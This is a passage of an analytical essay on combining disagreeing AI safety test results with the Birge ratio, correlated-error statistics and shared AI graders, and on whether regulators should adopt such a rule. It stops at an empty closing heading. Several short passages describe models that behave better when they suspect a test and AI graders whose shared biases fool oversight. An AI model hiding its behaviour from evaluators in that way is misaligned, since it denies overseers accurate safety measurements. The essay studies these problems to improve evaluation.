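Birge's rule makes sense for AI safety scores when the testers have agreed beforehand on what they are measuring. That means one model version, one set of safeguards, the same number of attempts and one written definition of failure. If the results still disagree and nobody can find the reason, widening all the uncertainties by the same factor is a defensible way to express that ignorance. If the testers know that their setups differ, they should publish the rates separately with a description of each setup, or use a random-effects model if they want an average across setups.

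The testers should also draw different cases from the same pool of prompts. If they all run the same 500 prompts, the same sampling error affects every result, and the results will scatter less than the sampling uncertainty predicts. R could then fall well below 1 even if the prompts are unrepresentative. Shared graders cause a similar problem.

The formulas for u become unreliable when a test has fewer than about ten failures. In that case, a compiler should work from the counts instead.

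An average that meets these conditions is still a failure rate on a particular test. Yu and colleagues combined benchmark failure rates with estimates of how often people make each kind of request in practice. They found that systems with similar scores could differ tenfold in estimated risk. Neither R nor τ accounts for the difference between test cases and real use, unless the testers chose their setups to represent real use.

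The width of the interval also depends on the number of testers. For the three invented results, the 95% interval, calculated on the log-odds scale with the t distribution, runs from 1% to 24%. If there had been nine testers, with three reporting each result, it would run from 3.6% to 8.4%. Published repeat tests are so rare that a Birge ratio for AI safety scores would usually be based on too few results to set an error bar, though two or three can be enough to reveal a disagreement that needs investigating.

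## What goes wrong when the measurements are not independent?

A large Birge ratio, R, shows that something is wrong with a set of results. The results can still be wrong when R is small, because an error that shifts every result by the same amount does not change R. The weighted mean shifts by the full amount of that error, while its stated uncertainty keeps shrinking as more results come in.

### R falls when the uncertainty should grow

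Suppose n laboratories report results with the same standard uncertainty u, and the errors of every pair have the same correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. Each laboratory's error then behaves like the sum of an error shared by all the laboratories, with variance ρu², and an independent error, with variance (1 − ρ)u².

The shared part moves the mean exactly as far as it moves each result, so it cancels out of the distances between them. Only the independent part contributes to χ², which therefore averages (n − 1)(1 − ρ), and so

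expected R² = 1 − ρ.

Averaging divides the variance of the independent part by n but does nothing to the shared part:

variance of the mean = ρu² + (1 − ρ)u²/n = (u²/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

A compiler who assumes independence claims a variance of u²/n, so the claimed uncertainty is too small by a factor of √(1 + (n − 1)ρ). As ρ increases, this factor grows and the Birge ratio R shrinks.

| ρ | Typical R | Factor needed for 5 results | Factor needed for 20 results | Independent results that 5 are worth |
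|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.18 | 1.70 | 3.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.87 | 1.41 | 2.40 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 2.14 | 4.25 | 1.1 |

With five results and a ρ of 0.5, R is typically about 0.7, so a compiler following Birge's rule leaves the claimed uncertainty unchanged, although it should be 1.73 times as large. An interval of two claimed uncertainties on either side of the mean then contains the true value only 75% of the time. The rule enlarges the uncertainty only when R exceeds 1, which happens in 9% of such cases, compared with 41% when the errors are independent.

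With five results, a low R is only a weak warning that they are correlated. R falls below 0.5 about 26% of the time when ρ is 0.5, and about 9% of the time when the results are independent and nothing is wrong.

### An error that nobody included

In that calculation, u covers the whole error, including the part the laboratories don't realize they share. But the stated uncertainty of a failure rate usually covers only sampling error, so it leaves out the mistakes of a shared grader.

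Suppose five evaluators each report a failure rate with a sampling uncertainty of 2 percentage points. They all use the same AI grader, which adds the same error to every result, with a standard uncertainty of 6 points. The results scatter by about 2 points, as expected from sampling alone, so R is near 1. Treating the results as independent gives an uncertainty of 2/√5, or 0.9 points, for their mean, but the true uncertainty is √(36 + 4/5), or 6.1 points. An interval of 1.8 points on either side of the mean, twice the claimed uncertainty, would contain the true rate only 23% of the time.

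Running more tasks does not remove this kind of distortion, as *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) points out. If each of the five evaluators ran a hundred times as many cases, the claimed uncertainty would fall to 0.09 points, but the true uncertainty would fall only to 6.0 points.

A shared grader does less harm when the aim is to compare two models. Suppose it catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers. Models with true failure rates of 5% and 10% would appear to fail at rates of 5.9% and 9.8%, so the gap shrinks but the order is right. The comparison is reliable only if the grader is equally accurate on both models. If it caught just 40% of the second model's failures, perhaps because they were subtler, that model's reported rate would be 5.8%, and the two would look about equally safe.

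### Using known correlations

When the correlations are known, a compiler can include them in the calculation. The covariance of two results is their correlation multiplied by both standard uncertainties. The compiler arranges the variances and covariances in a matrix V, lists the distances from the mean as r, and calculates

χ² = rᵀV⁻¹r.

If all the uncertainties are equal and every pair of results has the same correlation ρ, using the covariance matrix amounts to dividing the ordinary χ² by 1 − ρ, which brings its average back to n − 1. The covariance matrix also gives the correct uncertainty of the mean. For five results with u = 2 and ρ = 0.5, that uncertainty is 1.55, compared with 0.89 if the results are treated as independent.

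Kacker and colleagues point out that Birge's original test applies only to uncorrelated values but extends easily to values with known covariances. *Model selection in the average of inconsistent data* also gives a version of the Birge ratio for correlated data, but it mistakenly multiplies the covariance matrix by R. The factor has to be R² because the matrix's diagonal entries are squared uncertainties.

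When Mohr and colleagues widen the uncertainties of correlated data for CODATA, they keep the correlations unchanged. If they multiply both uncertainties in a pair by some factor, they multiply the covariance by the square of that factor. If they widen only one of the two, they multiply the covariance by the factor itself.

Three pairs among the sixteen values of G have a stated correlation. The largest, 0.351, is between the 1982 NIST result and the 1997 Los Alamos result, both of which involved the physicist Gabriel Luther. If CODATA had left the covariance of these two results unchanged when it multiplied the uncertainties by 3.9, their correlation would have fallen to 0.02, and they would have been treated as almost independent.

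The correlation hardly affects the average, because these two results carry about 1% of the weight, but it affects how well the two results agree. They differ by 1.8 standard uncertainties if we treat them as independent and by 2.2 if we include the correlation, which is above the usual limit of two. Results that share an error should lie closer together than independent ones, so a given gap between them is stronger evidence that something else is wrong.

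CODATA treats the other 117 pairs as uncorrelated, although twelve of the sixteen experiments used torsion balances. That is reasonable where nobody has found a common error, but there could still be one.

Margolis and Gill (2015), in *Least-squares analysis of clock frequency comparison data*, note that laboratories comparing atomic clocks do not normally report the correlations between their results, even when several results come from the same laboratory. They worked through an imaginary ten-day campaign in which four clocks yielded six frequency ratios, with correlations ranging from −0.10 to 0.95. Ignoring these correlations when combining the campaign with other data gave it too much weight, which biased the values and made their uncertainties too small.

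Some of those correlations came from shared data. If two measurements each last six days and overlap for three, and the error comes entirely from a clock they both use, their correlation is 3/√(6 × 6) = 0.5. The same arithmetic applies to test prompts. If two evaluators each run 500 prompts and have 250 in common, their sampling errors have a correlation of 0.5 when the model always behaves the same way on a given prompt, and a lower correlation when its behaviour varies.

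Margolis and Gill also describe a cruder remedy, which does not depend on scatter. The international working group that recommends clock frequencies typically multiplied the uncertainty of a weighted mean by two or three, because the measurements came from only a few independent research groups, or sometimes just one. A factor of two is correct for four equally precise results whose errors are identical. When Margolis and Gill added newer measurements, some of the best values shifted significantly, which they take as a sign that the caution was wise.

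### Negative weights

Including correlations can put the weighted average outside the range of the results. Suppose one evaluator reports a failure rate of 10% with a standard uncertainty of 1 point, and another reports 13% with an uncertainty of 3 points. If their errors have correlation ρ, the best weight for the second result is proportional to u₁² − ρu₁u₂. This is negative when ρ exceeds u₁/u₂, which is one third here, and the average then falls below 10%.

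| ρ | Weight of the 10% result | Weight of the 13% result | Average | Uncertainty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 10.3% | 0.95 |
| 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 10.0% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.07 | −0.07 | 9.8% | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 1.37 | −0.37 | 8.9% | 0.61 |

With a ρ of 0.5, the average is lower than both results, which is correct if the correlation is real. When ρ is above one third, the shared error affects the less precise result more strongly. If that result is the higher one, the shared error has probably pushed both up, so the best estimate lies below both.

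The danger comes from guessing ρ. A grader that shifts both rates by the same amount cannot produce a correlation above one third here, because the shared variance can't exceed the smaller of the two total variances. A compiler who cautiously assumed a ρ of 0.5 for every pair would be using a value that this kind of error cannot produce. One who guessed 0.9 would publish 8.9% with an uncertainty of 0.6 points, which is smaller than the uncertainty of either measurement, and the 8.9% would be further from the second measurement than the first measurement is.

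If ρ is only a guess, it is safer to weight the results as if they were independent and use ρ only to calculate the uncertainty. With a ρ of 0.5, this gives a weighted mean of 10.3% with an uncertainty of 1.1 percentage points.

### Counting one result four times

The most extreme shared error comes from entering the same result more than once. In the example of three evaluators, the developer found 10 failures in 500 cases, and the other two organisations measured failure rates of 5% and 9%. Suppose someone compiling the results finds the developer's result in a system card, a blog post, a leaderboard and a conference paper, and enters it four times.

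| | Developer entered once | Developer entered four times |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| R | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Widened uncertainty (points) | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Mean plus two widened uncertainties | 6.5% | 3.8% |

The top of the interval has dropped from 6.5% to 3.8%, well below what two of the three organisations measured, even though nobody has tested anything new. The copies pull the mean towards the developer's rate and make it look more precise. They also lower R, because they agree perfectly with one another. They distort a random-effects model in the same way, and its estimate falls from 5.1 ± 1.8% to 3.1 ± 0.7%.

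Exact copies are easy to catch if the compiler uses the full covariance matrix, because their correlation of 1 leaves the matrix without an inverse and the calculation fails. Near copies are harder to spot. They can arise when a developer runs the same prompts again or has the same grader mark the same answers several times. Repetition averages out random variation in the grader's verdicts, but *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) notes that it leaves systematic biases in place, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first. In that study, an AI grader agreed with its own earlier verdicts 86% of the time, while different graders agreed with one another 76% of the time, so measuring reliability only by repeating one grader would have missed some of the disagreement.

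### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Much evidence suggests that AI graders' errors are not independent, so using several graders may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In a second dataset, with 349 models and more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

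Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but accuracy had a larger effect in the first collection. There, being from the same company raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. More accurate graders may therefore make fewer mistakes but be more likely to make the same ones.

Kim and colleagues then used some models to grade others, treating the grader's own answers as correct. Each grader overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The effect was strongest for models from the same company as the grader.

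In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared 9 graders with 39 tested models. They measured how similar each model's mistakes were to each grader's, then had the graders mark the models' written answers without an answer key. Models whose mistakes were more like the grader's got higher marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this reflects accuracy, since good models resemble good graders, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after they controlled for accuracy. One grader, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41%, against 51% for the Llama model).

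*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies as a panel of graders. The models judged whether one sentence followed from the other in 1,000 pairs, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the formula behind the last column of the first table above, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent graders, and adding more graders with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was still wrong 9% of the time.

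Choosing graders from different companies helps less than one might hope. According to Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, if two graders have error rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two graders each miss 20% of unsafe answers. They would both miss 4% if their errors were independent, but 9.8% if the correlation between their errors, ρ, were 0.36. Lowering ρ to 0.26 would reduce this to 8.2%, while keeping ρ at 0.36 and cutting each grader's miss rate to 15% would reduce it to 6.8%. Gorbett and colleagues found much the same pattern when they read 15 models' verdicts on factual claims from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both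 models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When the verdicts were read another way, that share did not fall.

Using a different kind of grader may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 84 errors that a specialised decision model had made confidently and checked how three language models graded the same items. The language models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, where about 121 would be expected. Some of these may not be errors, if the human label departed from the written criteria that every grader received. That explanation fails for a set of medical items, because the physicians who labelled them were unanimous on 11 of the 12 in the sample.

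Some biases are common to AI graders but much weaker in people. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), AI graders' ratings of how wordy a response was correlated with its length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters. Adding more AI graders, or reporting how well they agree, would not expose a bias they share.

Most of these studies measured knowledge, reasoning or style, so their correlations may not carry over to safety tests. Shared error can also be small. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark on responding to cyberattacks, used three AI graders from different companies to score specific checkpoints in each run. A human expert marked a sample of the checkpoints without seeing the AI scores, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.96. The three graders differed mainly in how strict they were. One expert provides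 only limited evidence, but this result suggests that graders are less likely to share a misreading when the criteria are narrow and concrete.

### Shared tests and suspicious models

Evaluators with excellent, independent graders can still share an error that comes from their test cases. On the test in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84%, less than the best single model's 91%. A question with a tempting wrong option misleads most models at once, and a safety prompt with unusual wording could do the same.

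Suppose five evaluators run the same 500 prompts on a model with a true failure rate of 5%, and the model always behaves the same way on a given prompt. All five will report the same rate, so R will be 0. A compiler who treats the results as independent will report an uncertainty of 0.4 percentage points for the mean, but the true uncertainty is 1.0 points, the same as for a single evaluator.

A model that recognises tests can also bias every result in the same direction. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) calls such awareness a "standing confounder" for tests of whether models scheme against their developers. Suppose a model fails in 9% of ordinary cases but only 4% of cases it takes for tests. Five evaluators with different prompts and graders will all get results near 4%, and R will be near 1. The effect can be much larger, as it was in peralice's experiment with Fable 5.2.

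A model that suspects a test will usually behave better, so this effect, unlike sampling error, has a likely direction, and a symmetric error bar would misrepresent it. Evaluators can study it by changing the test environment. *Propensity Inference* (2026) varied features such as oversight and conflicts between goals, and recorded how often models in the Claude 4.5 family voiced suspicion. Counting voiced suspicion works only where evaluators can read a model's reasoning, and a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

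### Drifting towards earlier values

Lawrence suspected that the speed-of-light results shared an error because experimenters stopped looking for mistakes once their results agreed with the accepted value. Physicists have long worried about this habit, and *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* gives two reasons for concern. PDG's records show that some values have changed a great deal over the years, but never by more than one standard deviation at a time. Also, measurements of the electroweak force at two large accelerators, LEP and SLC, agreed with each other and with theory far too well, with a χ² per degree of freedom well below 1.

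This evidence can be read in other ways. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023), a sceptical article, discusses four quantities whose measurements fitted the averages of their day better than they fit today's values, with a χ² about half as large. It argues that the big shifts came when much more accurate techniques arrived, so the older experiments may have shared a flawed technique instead of copying one another. That is plausible, but the problem for the Birge ratio remains, because the results were not independent under either explanation.

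The usual remedy is blind analysis, in which experimenters complete their analysis without seeing the result. They may have a computer add a secret number to the result and remove the number only at the end. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* describes an early example by Frank Dunnington, who was measuring the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The result depended on an angle in the apparatus, which Dunnington did not measure accurately until the analysis was ready to publish.

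Blinding can change what gets published. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) describes how Luis Alvarez examined an experiment in which a group claimed to have discovered free quarks. The group had made several corrections to the data and chosen which runs to accept, so Alvarez suggested a blind analysis. The group published no further results on free quarks.

AI evaluators face the same temptation. If a developer has published a failure rate of 2%, an evaluator who finds 9% will probably recheck the grader, while one who finds 2.5% may not. To avoid this, an evaluator could choose the prompts, grader and cutoff score in advance and commit to publishing the resulting rate. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) describes a similar commitment among particle physicists, who agree to accept the result before they look at it. *Statistical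 Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* advises groups that analyse the same data to decide beforehand how to combine their results. This would also stop someone compiling results from picking the averaging method that gives the answer they want.

According to the sceptical article, blinding can hamper the search for systematic errors and hide unexpected events. This matters for evaluators, who learn a lot from reading strange transcripts. Particle physicists sometimes compromise by examining an early batch of data openly and leaving it out of the final result. Evaluators could do the same with their first hundred cases. Even perfect blinding removes only the drift towards known values, so five blinded evaluators who use the same faulty grader will still share its error.

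### How to measure what the results share

Two graders' verdicts can prove that they share some errors, but not how many. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, their answers look just like those of two models that are right. On three of the datasets, typically 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone could prove only 2 to 11 percentage points of that.

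A crossed design gives a partial estimate of ρ. Every grader marks the answers from every test set, instead of each evaluator using one grader and one test set. The table shows invented failure rates for one model.

| | Test set 1 | Test set 2 | Test set 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 4% | 5% | 3% | 4% |
| Grader B | 5% | 9% | 4% | 6% |
| Grader C | 6% | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| Average | 5% | 8% | 5% | 6% |

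A standard analysis of variance splits the total variance of 7.5 squared percentage points into 3.5 from differences between graders, 2.5 from differences between test sets, and 1.5 from everything else. Results from two evaluators who use the same grader on different test sets would therefore have a correlation of 3.5/7.5, or 0.47. If the evaluators shared the test set but not the grader, the correlation would be 2.5/7.5, or 0.33.

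A compiler can put these correlations into the covariance matrix. The mean of five evaluators' results has an uncertainty of 2.1 points if they all use the same grader on different test sets, compared with 1.2 points if they share neither a grader nor a test set. Three graders are too few to estimate the correlation ρ precisely, but a rough estimate is better than assuming ρ is zero.

Such designs are cheap with AI graders. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had several models score the same essays and found that they differed greatly in harshness. Measuring and correcting for this would cost a few hundred dollars. But providers sometimes changed the models without notice, and one grader became unavailable midway through the study, so estimates of harshness can go out of date.

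A crossed design shows only how the graders differ. If all three miss the same kind of failure, the overall average of 6% is too low, and the table does not show it. To detect this error, evaluators need something whose true failure rate they already know, as a laboratory checks its balance against a reference mass.

Suppose experts have established that a reference model fails on 10% of cases, and five evaluators report 5%, 6%, 6%, 6% and 7%. The results agree well, but their average is 4 points too low. But adding 4 points to every future result would be risky. If the graders miss 40% of failures, a reported rate of 3% should be corrected to 5%, not 7%. Evaluators could find out which correction is right by testing reference models with different failure rates.

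Evaluators can also check a grader against answers that people have labelled, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. If the grader catches a share q₁ of real failures and correctly passes a share q₀ of harmless answers, the corrected failure rate is

(reported rate + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

For a grader with a q₁ of 80% and a q₀ of 98%, a reported rate of 5.9% is corrected to 5%. The correction is uncertain, and everyone who uses the same labelled answers shares its error. If q₀ is estimated from 500 harmless answers, it is uncertain by 0.6 points, which makes the corrected rate uncertain by 0.8 points. The average of five evaluators' results, each with a sampling uncertainty of 1 point, would then have an uncertainty of 0.9 points, rather than the 0.4 it would have if their errors were independent. Because the size of the shared error is known, a compiler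 can include it in the covariance matrix.

The labelled answers have to resemble those in the test. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each grader separately on every model it marks, because its mistakes depend on how similar the grader and the model are. None of these checks would show how much better a model behaves when it suspects it is being tested, because they examine only the grader's verdicts on answers the model has already given. Measuring that requires comparing the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use.

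## Should a widening rule govern what AI developers publish?

No developer, evaluator or government appears to have proposed applying the Birge ratio, R, or any similar rule to AI safety results. The nearest proposals concern disclosure. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, such as the assumption that testers drew out a model's full abilities. The STREAM reporting standard includes a measure of uncertainty but no rule for results that disagree.

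A rule adapted from the physicists' practice might require anyone who publishes a failure rate for a model to collect every comparable result and publish R and the weighted mean, with the mean's uncertainty widened by Birge's rule. In the invented example of three evaluators who found failure rates of 2%, 5% and 9%, the developer would have to publish 3.4 ± 1.6%, with an R of 3.1, instead of its own 2%.

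### Arguments for a rule

The best argument for the rule is that readers would find out about disagreements. At present a developer can report 2% in its system card while an outside evaluator reports 9% in a blog post, and many people will see only one figure. Readers who saw an R of 3.1 beside the published figure would know that sampling error alone doesn't explain the gap between the tests.

The compiler also wouldn't have to accuse anyone of a mistake. Showing that a particular grader was too lenient takes evidence and time, and the developer may dispute it. Widening every error bar by a common factor lets the compiler publish a realistic uncertainty while the dispute continues. PDG does this for the same reason when it can't tell which experiment is at fault.

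Anyone with the counts could check the calculation in a few minutes, unlike most expert judgements about AI risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on such judgements when outsiders can't see the evidence. Cotra also writes that companies don't make standardized claims about risk that others could cleanly verify, and that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. But without settled methods, evaluators will often have measured different things, and R will then be meaningless even if it is calculated correctly.

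### Arguments against it

Widening error bars can also become a substitute for finding the fault. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), several graders scored the same 2,160 episodes of AI agents at work. The benchmark's own scoring and an AI judge reached the same verdict on only 56.2% of episodes, although the judge agreed with itself 98.2% of the time. People can read the disputed episodes and find out which grader was wrong, which would be far more useful than an average with a wide error bar. R might not even reveal the problem if the disagreements cancelled out in the overall rates.

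A widening rule would penalize careful testers for other testers' carelessness. In the three-evaluator example, the government tester's uncertainty would triple from 1 to 3 percentage points even if nothing was wrong with its test. One bad test can also greatly widen the uncertainty of an otherwise consistent set. Suppose two evaluators each find 10 failures in 500 cases. The mean is 2%, and the mean plus two uncertainties is 2.9%. A third evaluator, using a faulty grader, then reports 20 failures in 50 cases. The mean barely changes, but R rises to 3.9 and the mean plus two widened uncertainties becomes 5.6%.

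PDG's cutoff for imprecise results would exclude the third test, whose uncertainty of 6.9 points is well above the limit of 2.3. But a faulty test with 500 cases would pass, so someone would still have to judge its quality.

There may also never be enough comparable results to apply the rule to. Physicists can wait decades for another value of G, but developers replace their models within months. Evaluators also disagree about what to measure. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), an interview study of people who build safety benchmarks, describes approaches so different that it is unclear whether they "complement, contradict, or obviate each other". One participant did think benchmarks could hold developers accountable independently of the developers' own work, and a publication rule would serve the same purpose.

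An average can be the wrong basis for a safety decision even when the results are comparable. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that an evaluation can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities, but not an upper bound. If one team gets a model to plan a working cyberattack and three other teams fail, the model can plan a cyberattack. The other teams' failures may be due more to their methods than to the model, and averaging the four results would understate the capability the first team demonstrated.

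### How widening interacts with a safety limit

If a regulator limits a model's failure rate to 5%, the effect of a widening rule depends on whether the developer must prove that the rate is within the limit or the regulator must prove that it is above it.

If the developer must show that the mean plus twice its uncertainty is below 5%, the three-evaluator example passes without widening, at 4.4%, and fails with widening, at 6.5%. Failing seems right, since one evaluator found 9% and another found exactly 5%. Widening works as a precaution because the developer is responsible for resolving the disagreement.

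Now suppose the regulator can require extra safeguards only if the mean minus two uncertainties is above 5%. A later version of the model fails twice as often in every test, giving rates of 4%, 10% and 18%. The weighted mean is 7.0%, and subtracting two uncertainties gives 5.6%, so the regulator could require the safeguards. But R is now 4.5, and widening the uncertainty by that factor reduces the 5.6% to 0.7%. The regulator then couldn't require the safeguards, even though one evaluator had found a failure rate of 18%. Under this version of the rule, a developer benefits from disagreement between evaluators and has little reason to resolve it.

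Anthropic faced the same difficulty in 2026 over how much AI was speeding up its own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that the research was faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its report, it called a factor above 2 plausible. The non-profit evaluator METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

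METR also estimated a related quantity, how fast Anthropic's models were improving compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the estimate as 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If a threshold of 2 applied to this quantity, a company that had to prove it was below would fail, and so would a regulator that had to prove it was above. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

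Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Birge's rule would not have settled this range, because the figures come from overlapping data and do not scatter as independent measurements would. The useful information is which choices lead to which figure.

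A regulator would also need different limits for different kinds of failure. Yu and colleagues point out that doubling the failure rate within one category doubles the expected number of harmful exposures but may more than double the harm, for example with extremist material.

### Ways to game the rule

A developer that had to show a rate below 5% could change the outcome without making its model any safer. The table gives the mean plus two uncertainties for several versions of the three-evaluator example.

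| Results included | Without widening | With widening |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 4.4%, pass | 6.5%, fail |
| All except the outside evaluator's 9% | 3.9%, pass | 5.6%, fail |
| The developer's own 2% only | 3.3%, pass | 3.3%, pass |
| All three, with 50,000 cases in the developer's test | 2.1%, pass | 2.5%, pass |

The developer would not pass by leaving out only the worst result, because the other two still disagree. It passes if it omits both outside results, since R is undefined for a single measurement and the rule then requires no widening. A developer that never invited outside testers would also pass. The rule therefore needs a minimum number of independent results, or a default widening factor for developers with only one, like the safety factor Shlyakhter proposed for physical measurements. It also needs a public register in which evaluators record each test before running it,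 so that others can tell when a result is missing.

Running more cases is harder to object to, because larger tests are normally better, but it lets the developer's 2% dominate the average. With a random-effects average, the mean plus two uncertainties would be about 8.6%, and the developer would fail however many cases it ran. Entering a favourable result more than once also lowers the figure, as in the example where the developer's result was entered four times.

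Whether the developer passes also depends on the formula. Pooling the three evaluators' counts gives a mean of 4.8%, and adding twice its uncertainty gives 6.0%, so the developer fails even without widening. Whoever writes the rule therefore has to choose the formula before anyone sees the results.

Overstating an uncertainty can help a developer when the regulator has to prove that a system is unsafe. Suppose the regulator must show that the failure rate is above 5%, and the only test finds 40 failures in 500 cases, or 8%. The sampling uncertainty is 1.2 points, so the rate minus two uncertainties is 5.6%. If the developer claims an uncertainty of 1.6 points, that figure drops to 4.8% and the developer avoids the safeguards. Overstating works against the developer when it has to prove safety. In the three-evaluator example, doubling the developer's stated uncertainty reduces R from 3.1 to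 2.4, but its favourable result loses weight, and the mean plus two widened uncertainties rises from 6.5% to 8.1%.

Publishing the counts would prevent most of this, because anyone could then calculate the sampling uncertainty. Evaluators could list other sources of error separately, with the evidence for each.

### Four ways to report disagreement

A widened average is only one option. The table shows what four different rules would produce for the three evaluators.

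| Rule | What the public would see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every source with R, but no average | 2%, 5% and 9%, with R = 3.1 | No single figure to compare with a limit |
| Publish a widened average | 3.4 ± 1.6% | Large or lenient tests can dominate |
| Use the highest credible result | 9% | Chance and false alarms push it upwards |
| Require an investigation above a set R | The rates, then an explanation | Investigations take time and may fail |

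Publishing every source's result without an average is the safest choice when nobody knows whether the tests measured the same thing. It keeps the information that an average loses, and readers who want an average can calculate one. However, it leaves a regulator to decide which figure to use.

Using the highest credible result prevents a developer from offsetting a bad result with more tests. This suits dangerous abilities, where one success proves that the model has the ability, better than failure rates, where the highest of many results is partly luck. If the true failure rate is 4%, an evaluator with 500 cases has about an 11% chance of finding a rate above 5%. With ten such evaluators, the chance that at least one does is about two in three. This rule would therefore give developers a reason to invite as few evaluators as possible.

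Rare failures are a partial exception. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares two possible failure rates, one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, for a model tested on 520 cases. A single failure is 1.54 times as probable at the higher rate, while a clean record is about 1.3 times as probable at the lower rate. Both results are therefore weak evidence, though the single failure is stronger.

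At failure rates ten times lower, a single failure provides about 26 times as much evidence as a clean record. Once the higher of the two rates is above about 0.13%, a clean record provides more evidence than a failure. The case for acting on one bad result is therefore much stronger for rare, catastrophic failures than when the limit is 5%.

R is better at detecting disagreement than at correcting for it, so its best use is to trigger a duty to investigate. The duty should depend on how likely the disagreement is to arise by chance, not on a fixed value of R, because the same R is stronger evidence when there are more results. With a 5% threshold, three evaluators would have to investigate whenever R exceeded 1.73.

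Investigators can often make quick progress by exchanging transcripts and regrading them. But some disagreements will last, as the eight-year search for the error in PTB's measurement of G shows. Regulators therefore need a provisional figure, and the highest credible result is a reasonable choice until someone explains the disagreement. The developer would then have a strong incentive to help find the cause, whereas it might be able to wait if regulators used an average with a widened uncertainty.

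The best of these options is to publish every source with its counts, along with R, and to require an investigation when R is too high. Developers could add a widened average when evaluators agreed on their setup in advance and still can't explain why their results differ. A low R should not exempt anyone from other checks, because evaluators who share a faulty grader may agree perfectly.

### Who would run it

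CODATA's Task Group on Fundamental Constants is a useful model because it separates compiling from measuring. Laboratories publish their results, and the group decides which to include, explains its corrections and publishes the factors it used. Its members can have ties to the laboratories. Mohr and Newell, who helped write the 2022 report, work at NIST, which produced one of the sixteen values of G. Because the group publishes its input data, other physicists can check whether such ties affected the outcome.

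CODATA revises its values every four years, by which time an AI model is long out of date, so the compilers of an AI version would need to update their figures within weeks of each new result. They would also need a way to obtain unfavourable results, because a developer may not want anyone to see a high failure rate, whereas physicists generally want their measurements of G included in the average.

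The developers should not run such a group themselves. *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* argues that people often cite evaluation numbers side by side even though the methods behind them differ, and that outside auditors should do the measuring. METR has already shown that one evaluator can examine several developers under a common process. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave METR access to its most capable internal models.

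A single evaluator makes results easier to compare, but it uses the same methods, and may make the same mistakes, at all four companies. R requires at least two independent evaluators for each model. A group of government institutes could compile the results and leave most of the testing to others, but it would need public funding and the legal power to obtain data.

### What the law requires

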